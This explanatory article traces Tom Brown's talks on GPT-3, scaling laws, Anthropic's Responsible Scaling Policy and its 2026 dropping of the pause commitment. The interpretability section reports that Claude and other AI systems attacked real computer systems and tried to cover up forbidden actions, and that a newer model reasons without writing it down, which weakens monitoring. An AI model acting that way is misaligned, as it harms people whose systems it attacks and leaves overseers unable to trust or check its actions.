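# Tom Brown's interviews and talks on scaling, compute and AI safety

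## Tom Brown's career and his first public talks

Tom Brown is an engineer and a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. As its Chief Compute Officer, he is in charge of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Before that he worked at OpenAI, where he led the engineering of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He rarely spoke in public until 2026. That year he also became Anthropic's back channel to the White House, as Shultz reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026).

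Tom Brown has seven appearances on record. Four are in the profile *Tom Brown* at the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI. The others are a dinner chat, a Y Combinator interview and a customer slot in an Amazon Web Services keynote. At that keynote, Amazon announced Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of AI chips that it was building with Anthropic (Albergotti, *Amazon announces new 'Rainier' AI compute cluster with Anthropic*, 2024).

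| Date | Occasion | With | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Remote talk on GPT-3 | Fellow researchers | 20 minutes |
| December 2023 | Salesforce Ventures dinner, San Francisco | David Schmaier of Salesforce | Edited excerpts |
| 2 December 2024 | Amazon Web Services keynote, Las Vegas | Peter DeSantis of Amazon | About 7 minutes |
| January 2025 | Anthropic co-founders' conversation | Six co-founders | Over 30 minutes |
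| August 2025 | Y Combinator's show *The Light Cone* | Y Combinator partners | Over 34 minutes |
| 2 September 2026 | G20 Innovation Ministerial, North Carolina | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | — |
| 29 September 2026 | America.gov launch, White House | Jensen Huang, Elon Musk | 26 minutes |

### From startups to OpenAI

Brown has told the story of how he got into AI three times, most fully to the startup accelerator Y Combinator. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* is an automatic transcript of that account. In 2009, at 21 and just out of MIT, he was the first employee at a startup two friends had founded. He was later the first engineer at MoPub, a mobile-advertising company, where he says he was "really bad at programming". He co-founded a company in Y Combinator's winter 2012 batch and left halfway through the batch, still unsure what the company was building. He then worked at Grouper,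 a dating service that sent groups of friends on blind dates. One of its keenest customers was Greg Brockman, an engineer who later co-founded OpenAI.

Brown left Grouper in June 2014, burnt out. That same year, he told Lutnick at the G20 event, some friends put it to him that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, meaning the next 50 years. It sounded crazy to him, but if it did happen it would be "the biggest, most important thing that ever happens to humanity", in the words that IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026) quotes. (The headline has his job wrong.)

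Speaking at Y Combinator, he recalled that other friends were less keen. They found the plan "weird and bad", thought AI safety about as urgent as overpopulation on Mars, and doubted he would be any good at it. He also doubted himself. He said he had got a B minus, or possibly a C plus, in linear algebra, the mathematics behind neural networks, and he believed the field only had room for superstars.

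Anthropic published a conversation among its co-founders in which Brown appears to describe what his advisers thought. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the startup background and the six months of "flip flopping" match what Brown said elsewhere. Some advisers told him that he would have to be very good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to help with AI safety. Others didn't expect dramatic AI to arrive at all. Only a few thought his plan was a good idea.

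He studied anyway, and told Y Combinator that a three-month contract with the streaming company Twitch paid for six months of it. He took an online machine-learning course, did practice problems from the competition site Kaggle, and studied *Linear Algebra Done Right* and a statistics textbook. He also bought a graphics chip with leftover startup credits. He wanted to join DeepMind, Google Brain or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the three places where he thought he could do the work.

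As soon as OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Brown wrote to Brockman, admitted the B minus and offered to mop floors. Brockman replied that very few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, which make many computers work on one job. A couple of months later, OpenAI needed someone to build a StarCraft environment, software that lets an AI program play the strategy game, and Brown joined as one of its first 20 employees. He did no machine learning there for nine months. (He told Y Combinator that he joined about a year after leaving Grouper, but that is too early; according to the co-founders' conversation, he was still consulting advisers in 2016.) The advisers seem to have misjudged which skill would be scarce, since OpenAI had plenty of researchers but was short of engineers.

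After a year he left for Google Brain, stayed a year, and came back. The build-up to GPT-3 then took up 2018 and 2019. It included a move from Google's TPU chips, which had run GPT-2, to GPUs. Brown said the team switched partly because PyTorch on GPUs was better to work with than TensorFlow on TPUs, which let them experiment faster.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. Brown is the first of the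 paper's 31 authors, four of whom contributed equally.

The usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and specified the task entirely in the prompt. Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. In a zero-shot test the model got only an instruction, in a one-shot test an instruction and one worked example, and in a few-shot test typically 10 to 100 examples. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across those settings. The best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%.

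The argument for building something so large came from scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted curves to the results. Brown is one of the ten authors; he and three colleagues wrote the optimized code for the Transformer, the network design that GPT models use. For compute the fit was

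L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how one chops text into tokens. It holds when data are plentiful and the model is the best size for the budget. In other words, loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

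That looks like a poor rate of return. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about model size and data, noting that each doubling of either lowers the loss by only a few percent. The result was still worth acting on because the relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending, so a laboratory could estimate what a much bigger model would achieve before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues did note that the curve must flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. They also calculated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times bigger and use only about twice the data, which favoured very large models like GPT-3.

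### The August 2020 talk

Brown gave his first public talk on GPT-3 over video, a few months after the paper came out. The transcript is in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (2020). He began by bluntly criticizing GPT-2. Its zero-shot results looked respectable only against weak baselines; for summarization, the baseline was three sentences picked at random. He was interested in how the scores rose with model size. GPT-2 gave slight evidence that bigger models would keep improving, and physicists then developed that idea into detailed predictions. He called their result a production function, the economist's term for a rule that links inputs to output. The inputs here are parameters, data and compute, and the output is loss.

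Brown described GPT-3 as a test of whether loss would keep falling along the scaling curve, whether in-context learning would improve with size, and whether lower loss would go with better scores on actual tasks. Beforehand Brown, the lead engineer, gave the curve about a 60% chance of continuing. The physicists, with their faith in "the law of straight lines", were more confident. By his count, GPT-3 took about a thousand times the compute of GPT-2. The scaling formula implies that this increase would lower loss by about 29%. Brown and colleagues found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the curve, though one success can't settle whether his 60% estimate was too cautious.

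The evidence on in-context learning was a chart averaging 42 benchmarks, on which the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widened as models grew. Brown called it a weird plot and admitted that an earlier version had mixed in a translation score on a different scale. Lower loss brought better performance on most tasks but not all. One exception was judging whether one sentence implies another, where GPT-3's scores were flat and no better than guessing.

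He put that failure among the problems he thought solvable, along with an outdated architecture (Google's T5 model had a better one) and the cost. GPT-3 was "incredibly expensive and inconvenient" because it cost a lot to train and run, and needed a complicated distributed system to run at all. The paper reports that a bug had let some benchmark questions into the training data, and the team could not afford to train the model again, so they estimated how much the error had affected the results.

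He expected other faults to outlast GPT-4. Nobody could tell what was going on inside the model. It was not robust, since its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy and it behaved strangely on unfamiliar inputs. It also kept the biases of its training text and was trained only to predict the next token. He said these were faults of deep learning in general and that more scale would probably not remove them. He was right at least about interpretability, which he still described as a long-term bet five years later at Y Combinator.

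When asked about the future, Brown said he didn't know what would happen, and he urged his listeners to spend two hours writing down their predictions and what would change their minds. But he was "pretty certain" that "the stakes are becoming high", as resources were pouring in and AI was likely to "permeate every aspect of our lives" within five to ten years. He thought this gave researchers a responsibility ("with great parameters comes great responsibility") to work on the faults that scale wouldn't fix. These faults slowed everyone down, and any laboratory could adopt a solution at once, so he considered interpretability and robustness "the most obvious public good". He also wanted rival groups to keep talking, partly so that concerns would spread as fast as good ideas.

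Brown's forecast covers August 2025 to August 2030. By September 2026 Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was discussing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether having a billion users was a disadvantage. That is about one person in eight using one company's products, so the forecast looks good on reach. The claim about "every aspect" looks less well supported. At the start of the forecast period, Brown told Y Combinator that the coding work Claude did well was a tiny fraction of what businesses do. He also never said what would make the forecast wrong, though he had asked his audience to write that down.

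### The Salesforce Ventures chat

Brown's next known appearance was a fireside chat with Schmaier, Salesforce's president, at a dinner attended by startup founders and Fortune 500 executives. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published edited extracts on 19 December 2023 as *In Conversation With Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown*, and elsewhere dates the dinner to the same month.

By then Anthropic had an answer to one of the faults on his 2020 list, that language models are trained only to predict text. The standard remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people vote a model's answers up or down and training steers the model towards the answers they liked. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, a person writes a constitution, a document describing what it means to be helpful, harmless and honest. A second model, rather than people, then judges whether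 the assistant followed it in exchanges with users. Brown described this as a way to "take a simple document and turn it into a model personality".

In the co-founders' conversation, his colleagues recalled that the first versions of the method were complicated. They simplified it to something like a multiple-choice exam, a format models already handled well, with a prompt telling the model what to look for. The method is attractive because rewriting a document is far cheaper than collecting a new round of human votes. Its weakness is that if the model acting as judge misinterprets a principle, training will teach that misinterpretation.

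Brown also described how the image generator Midjourney used one model to check another. It passed users' prompts through Claude Instant, a small, cheap model, to check whether they broke Midjourney's terms of service. Users could appeal if their prompts were flagged, and the appeals went to "Claude Instant's boss", the larger Claude 2.1, which took longer and sometimes reversed the decision. This keeps costs down because the expensive model handles only disputed cases. However, appeals can correct only prompts that were wrongly flagged, since nobody appeals when the small model lets a bad prompt through.

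Brown said Claude 2.1 made half as many factual errors as Claude 2 had about four months earlier, so a customer at 98% accuracy might reach 99% in another four months and 99.9% in perhaps a year. If errors halved every four months, going from 98% to 99.9% would take about 17 months, so his estimate of a year was a little optimistic. He thought "weak AGI" (artificial general intelligence) had already arrived, in the sense that people could talk with ChatGPT or Claude and find it somewhat intelligent. He would be surprised if models suddenly stopped improving as compute grew, and he expected them to be better at engineering than he was at some point.

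## The conversation among Anthropic's co-founders

About a year after the Salesforce dinner, Brown and six other founders of Anthropic talked on camera for about 50 minutes. The video's description, copied in *Tom Brown*, lists the others as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Daniela Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. That profile dates the conversation to January 2025, but they probably recorded it in late 2024. One founder mentions the Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Another mentions a recent "big rewrite" of a safety policy whose second version took effect on 15 October.

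The forum post *Anthropic leadership conversation* helps to tell the speakers apart because it labels quotations with names and times. It confirms that Brown called Anthropic's safety policy a "holy document". It also shows that Olah made the remark that the policy "creates healthy incentives", which *Tom Brown* wrongly credits to Brown. A few other passages are identifiable as Brown's because the speaker runs compute, came to AI from startups, or describes a jump in Claude's coding that a colleague later refers to as "what Tom talked about".

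### Fermi and the atomic bomb

Brown said that he and his colleagues got into AI when it was far from clear that anything would come of it. He compared them to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted that an atomic bomb would work. Brown said Fermi was "just a good scientist" who saw some evidence for a bomb and a lot against it, but decided to work on it anyway because it would be a big deal if it worked. Brown thought AI looked similar between 2015 and 2017, except that the evidence for it was growing.

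The argument is that a possibility deserves attention in proportion to its probability times its stakes. If something has a one in ten chance of happening but would matter a hundred times as much as whatever else you might work on, it deserves ten times the attention. So the argument applied even if Brown didn't believe dramatic AI was coming, as long as he couldn't rule it out.

One objection is that this reasoning would favor any story with big enough stakes, however thin the evidence. Brown's mention of "increasing evidence" suggests a reply. A person can start with a modest probability and keep checking whether it rises, which is different from staking everything on a story that nobody can test.

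The comparison explains why someone should take a possibility seriously, but not what to do about it. Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard, whom one of the founders had mentioned earlier in the conversation, took the bomb seriously because he was worried about it, and his worry helped to start the American bomb project. Critics accuse Anthropic of similarly helping to build a technology it worries about.

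### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties the safety and security measures the company must take to how dangerous its models' capabilities are. One of the founders recalled working out the idea in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They first thought of capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd, so they moved to a series of thresholds. They also wanted an outsider to design the scheme, because rival companies would be less likely to adopt one that came from a competitor. Christiano designed it, and Anthropic announced its own version in September 2023, within a month or two of his.

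During the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and tested its models for signs of them. Before a model reached the next threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't do that in time, it had committed to pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance.

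Brown compared the RSP to the US Constitution. He thought the country stays on the rails partly because every American considers the Constitution a big deal and gets mad at anyone who treads on it, and that the RSP does the same job inside Anthropic. Daniela Amodei liked the analogy but added that the Constitution is supported by courts, a presidency and Congress, and that Anthropic was still learning to build its equivalents. The comparison is weakest on how each document is changed. Amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the RSP after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

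### Agreeing with people who expect slow progress

Brown's most distinctive point came from his own job. As head of compute he deals with outsiders who disagree about how fast AI will improve. He has sympathy for the slow end of that range because he started there himself. His own experience had changed quickly: six months earlier he hadn't used Claude for coding at all, and when he asked the audience at a recent Y Combinator talk who did, he reckoned that 95% of the hands went up. (A Y Combinator audience is hardly a typical one.)

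Because of the RSP, Brown doesn't need to convince people that AI will advance quickly. He tells them that Anthropic needn't take extreme safety measures until "stuff gets really intense". When they reply that this won't happen for a long time, he says that in that case Anthropic doesn't have to take those measures yet.

It's a neat use of a conditional promise. Suppose one side expects dangerous models in two years and the other in twenty. They won't agree on how much to spend on safeguards today, but they can agree on what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. However, the sceptics agree because they expect to have to do nothing for years, so nobody finds out how firmly they meant it until the condition is met and the promise has to be kept.

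The promise also depends on tests that give warning in time. Kaplan said that choosing the tests and thresholds had been much harder than he expected, because there is a large grey area between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. One founder answered that nobody can predict the grey areas, so it was better to run into them early, while the stakes were lower. Another pointed out that testers can show what a model can do but struggle to show what it can't, since there may be some trick they haven't thought of.

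Anthropic had already run into this problem. The first RSP called for a buffer, so that tests would detect danger while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up short of the dangerous level. In an October 2024 review, included on its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved the tests, but it also gave a fast-improving model more time to cross a danger threshold between them.

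The hardest threshold to judge has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if research automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined advance is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance.

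In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. By 10 November the company had decided it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the share prospectus, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short, though it wasn't certain.

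So the warning came early, as Brown's bargain requires. But it was based on a forecast, and he and the sceptical outsiders already disagreed about forecasts, so someone who expects slow progress can reject this forecast too.

### What became of the promise to pause

The changes to the RSP in 2025 were modest. The March version split the AI research threshold in two and added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. The May version loosened the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

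Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite and dropped the general commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels implicitly required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

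Anthropic explains its reasoning in the policy. It argues that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If a careful company stopped while others carelessly carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't promise to follow the recommendations alone. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". It has met some of these goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished a project on finding holes in its own safeguards nearly three months early.

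Anthropic has dropped the commitment that stood when Brown called the RSP a holy document, which was to hold back any model it couldn't make safe. It still makes a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. That condition is hard to meet in a field where, as Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026, the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

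People disagree about how firm the commitment to pause ever was. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor wrote that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had made a commitment it could not back out of. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. They have a strong case, since the old policy was meant for a moment when safety required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic removed the pause because the sacrifice might become too great.

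Anthropic can still pause when it chooses. In November 2026 it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. The delay is better evidence of caution than any wording, but the company's current leaders made that decision and can reverse it.

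### The race to the top

The founders call their case for building powerful AI at all a "race to the top". They argued that if a company can be both safe and commercially successful, its rivals will have a reason to copy its safety measures. They said customers prefer models that don't make things up and are hard to misuse, and researchers prefer to work at responsible companies. Two of them summed up the idea as "export the seat belts". Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he pressures rivals by asking recruits who join because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he said, soon become more interested in the practice.

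In the recording, Dario Amodei's evidence was that the three most prominent AI companies had policies like the RSP within a few months of Anthropic's. According to GovAI, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Clark's claim that rivals almost immediately "cloned" Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for severe risks, is less well supported. A commenter on *Anthropic leadership conversation* who had worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities recalled that the leading companies all began such testing in 2022, apparently without Anthropic's prompting. The commenter knew of no close copy of the team.

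The main objection is that another leading laboratory also speeds up the race. One of the founders admitted that he had worried about this. He wasn't sure another AI lab would do the world any good, and for a long time he pressed the others to start a nonprofit for safety research. He changed his mind because he thought the mission required a company. The founders' broader reply was that refusing to compete would be a noble failure, because it would leave the decisions to people who care less about safety.

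By 2026 Amodei openly accepted part of the objection. He wrote that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic leads others into both a race towards safety and a race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if its standard of safety is still far too low, as he believes. He also noted Amodei's concession that the race to the top works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case that Anthropic must lead.

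The 2026 rewrite of the RSP makes the founders' argument harder to sustain. They had said that a successful, careful company would lead the rest of the industry to follow its example. Anthropic then dropped its pause commitment because it couldn't count on other companies to do the same. The two positions are compatible if rivals will copy relatively easy measures, such as publishing a safety policy, but not demanding ones, such as stopping work on a model. The measures that matter most may be the demanding ones.

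### Trust and the 80% pledge

The founders attributed much of Anthropic's success to their trust in each other. One of them, apparently Daniela Amodei, told Brown, as someone who had worked at other startups, how hard it is to get a large group to share a mission. Another founder agreed that each of them had got into AI to help the world, and gave "the 80% pledge thing" as an example of something they all thought they should obviously do.

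None of them explained the pledge. A commenter on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, citing someone at Anthropic, wrote that all the founders had committed to donate 80% of their shares in the company. The commenter had heard that the founders had set the shares aside in some way but hadn't yet donated any. This account is second-hand, and the commenter didn't say when the founders must give the money or to whom.

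In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The pledged shares now have a public price, and the founders can more easily turn them into donations once they are free to sell. The listing also makes it easier to check whether they keep their word. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price, since a founder who keeps it gains only $20 from every $100 rise in the value of his stake. It doesn't remove that interest, and a founder who cares about the causes that will get the other $80 may want the price to rise just as much. But caution doesn't always lower the share price, and the shares rose by about 7% when Anthropic announced its training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

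## The Y Combinator interview of August 2025

Brown gave his fullest account of Anthropic's products and chips on *The Light Cone*, in an episode Y Combinator published on 19 August 2025. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, and several colleagues questioned him for about 35 minutes. The automatic transcripts need some care, since InfoCaptor's version doesn't identify the speakers and gives Brown's linear algebra grade, which may have been a C plus, as "C++".

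Brown began with a lesson for the show's audience, people who start companies. He said he had waited for tasks at school like a dog waiting for its bowl, but had to hunt like a wolf at his first startup because the company would fail by default. At the end he advised young people to take more risks and to work on things that would impress their friends or make an idealized version of themselves proud. His friends thought his own move into AI was a bad idea, so it met only the second standard.

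### The straight line

Brown told the hosts that the scaling laws convinced him to switch all his work to scaling. He said the line was very straight, and laboratories were spending so little on training that they could easily spend much more. He isn't a physicist, and only later learned that physicists find such power laws "all over the place". The scaling laws were the first he had seen anywhere near computer science.

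Brown recalled the line running over 12 orders of magnitude, which he called "a stupidly large amount". In the 2020 scaling paper, some trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, according to the abstract, and the compute curve covers eight. GPT-3 then extended that curve by about two more. So he was probably overstating the range by a factor of a hundred or more, but his argument still holds with the smaller range.

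What he saw in 2020 also included a second trend, in algorithms. Danny Hernandez and Brown measured it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They asked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier that had been a breakthrough in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. (In the interview Brown modestly credited the paper to Hernandez alone.)

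The two trends multiply, because a better algorithm gets more out of every unit of compute. Halving the requirement every 16 months means getting about 1.7 times as much from the same compute each year. If a laboratory also triples its compute every year, its effective compute grows about fivefold a year. After three years it has grown about 128-fold, compared with 27-fold from tripling alone. Under the formula in the scaling paper, that would lower the loss by about 22% instead of 15%. This is only an illustration, because Hernandez and Brown measured image classifiers, and language models may improve faster or slower.

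Brown recalled many researchers complaining that scaling was inelegant brute force and a waste of money on GPUs. He said people were still mad about it, though they were different people. He answered with what he called Anthropic's slogan, "do the stupid thing that works".

The critics had a point about waste, at least for GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that laboratories had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and they found that about 20 would be best. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and beat it on most tests. Their method was still a way of scaling, though a better one. Brown's claim is consistent with this, since he said that more compute reliably produces more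 intelligence "with the right recipe".

### Scaling after the interview

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. This gave outsiders a rare chance to see whether pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still improving. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the sample.

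Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical chance that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

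A power law alone wouldn't produce that bend, because if compute grows by the same factor every year, the yearly fall in loss slowly shrinks. So either OpenAI's effective compute began growing much faster, or something was holding the earlier models back. In *gw's Shortform*, forum contributor gw (2026) argues for the second explanation, writing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly catching up and shouldn't last.

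The data fit this story fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart. He cautions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison.

When Brown praised the straight line in August 2025, pretraining at OpenAI had barely improved for two years. Models were still getting better, largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for answers that work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. Loss can't measure such gains. Brown's co-founder Kaplan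 noted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), when he published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

All this supports Brown's broad claim that models would keep improving. It is weaker evidence for the scaling law, which relates loss to compute, because these charts plot loss against dates. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the x-axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's flat years came from using too little compute for pretraining or from using more with little improvement.

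### Leaving OpenAI

At OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei ran a safety group and a scaling group. Brown said the people in the two groups worked together extremely well and took the scaling laws more seriously than anyone else there. If the scaling trend continued, it would lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They expected humanity to "hand off control" to such systems at some point. Brown hoped that the systems would be aligned with people and the transition would go well, but thought it might not. They wanted an institution that could "handle the weight of that", and the core members left to start Anthropic.

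Brown described the handoff as something that will happen, and nobody on the show asked him why it must. One could accept everything he said about scaling and still think that people should keep control, or at least not give it up until they understand the systems much better. Kaplan sounded closer to that view in December 2026, when he wrote that because alignment remains uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI unsupervised.

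Brown said it "wasn't clear at all" to him at the time that leaving OpenAI was right for the world, but that in hindsight it seems to have been a good choice. He didn't explain that judgment, and moved on to how unlikely Anthropic's success had looked. OpenAI had a billion dollars and the famous names, while Anthropic had seven founders working through the pandemic with no definite plan for a product. Anthropic's success shows that the founders were right to think they could build a company. Whether the world is better for it depends on whether the "race to the top" argument holds up against the objections to it.

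About 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months. Brown spent the first year building the systems to train a model and getting the compute, along with chores such as opening the company's Brex account. He believes the company's weak prospects helped its culture. The first hundred or so employees could have had more money and prestige elsewhere, so they came for the mission, and they speak up when a colleague seems to be working for something else. He said this had kept office politics out even at about 2,000 people, though a founder may be slow to hear about such politics.

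### The Claude that Anthropic held back

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a version of its first Claude model running as a chatbot in Slack, and Y Combinator's staff were using it. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic could apparently have released its chatbot first, and its decision to wait has become part of its reputation for caution.

Brown's account is less flattering and more believable. He said the founders didn't know whether launching would be good for the world and hadn't really thought through how the company would have a good effect. They also lacked the computer systems to serve the public, because they had put off building them while they were undecided. Brown considers that a mistake, saying they "hesitated for too long".

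So caution did play a part, but Anthropic never had a finished product that it chose to keep off the market. The episode also suggests that a company that may want to hold back a model should still prepare to release it, because holding back a model it couldn't release isn't really a choice. But once the company has paid for the machines, it has a strong reason to use them.

Anthropic relaunched its API, the programming interface through which other companies build on Claude, only after ChatGPT appeared. Its own chat service came later.

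### The bet on interpretability

The hosts raised interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Brown called it a long-term bet. He said that models weren't that scary yet but would be at some point, and that Anthropic hoped to have some ability to see what was happening inside them by then.

That point came sooner than "long-term" implies. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

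Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so someone who can only read what it writes will miss more. The alternative is to inspect its internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

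Brown was right that the need would come. But he was betting on the slow research programme aimed at full understanding, and the models became worrying before it could provide that. The team has had to use the parts of the programme that work.

### Coding and benchmarks

Brown said it wasn't clear that Anthropic would succeed as a company until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. Tan and his colleagues had seen the startups they fund choose OpenAI by default throughout 2023. Claude's share then rose from single digits to 20 or 30%, with coding well ahead of other uses.

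Anthropic didn't plan this in any detail. Some people there wanted the model to be good at code and worked on it, and the company pushed much harder after customers reacted so strongly. The next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, surprised them again with how well it could carry out a coding job over many steps. Brown gave an example of how uneven the skills were. A friend of his had a program's compiled file but not its source code. In ten minutes, Claude produced a readable version in C, with variable names it had made up. She thought it would have taken her three days.

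One host said founders preferred Claude for coding by far more than its benchmark scores would predict. Brown thought the most likely reason was that other big labs have teams whose whole job is to raise those scores, and Anthropic has none. He joked that Anthropic could set up such a team under marketing and then ignore it. Anthropic's researchers work towards unpublished internal benchmarks, and its engineers use Claude for their own work and report how well it does.

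The worry about gaming benchmarks is sound, since a team that trains for a particular test can raise the score without making the model more useful. But Brown was describing how his rivals work, and customers can't inspect a private benchmark. Startups' decisions to spend their own money on Claude are better evidence, although Y Combinator's companies mostly build software and may not want what other customers want.

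Some of what Anthropic cares about is hard to measure. Brown said it's hard to tell, for example, whether Claude has "a good heart". Amanda Askell's team, which works on Claude's character, wants Claude to be like a good world traveller, someone who leaves people of very different backgrounds feeling good about the conversation.

### Claude as the user

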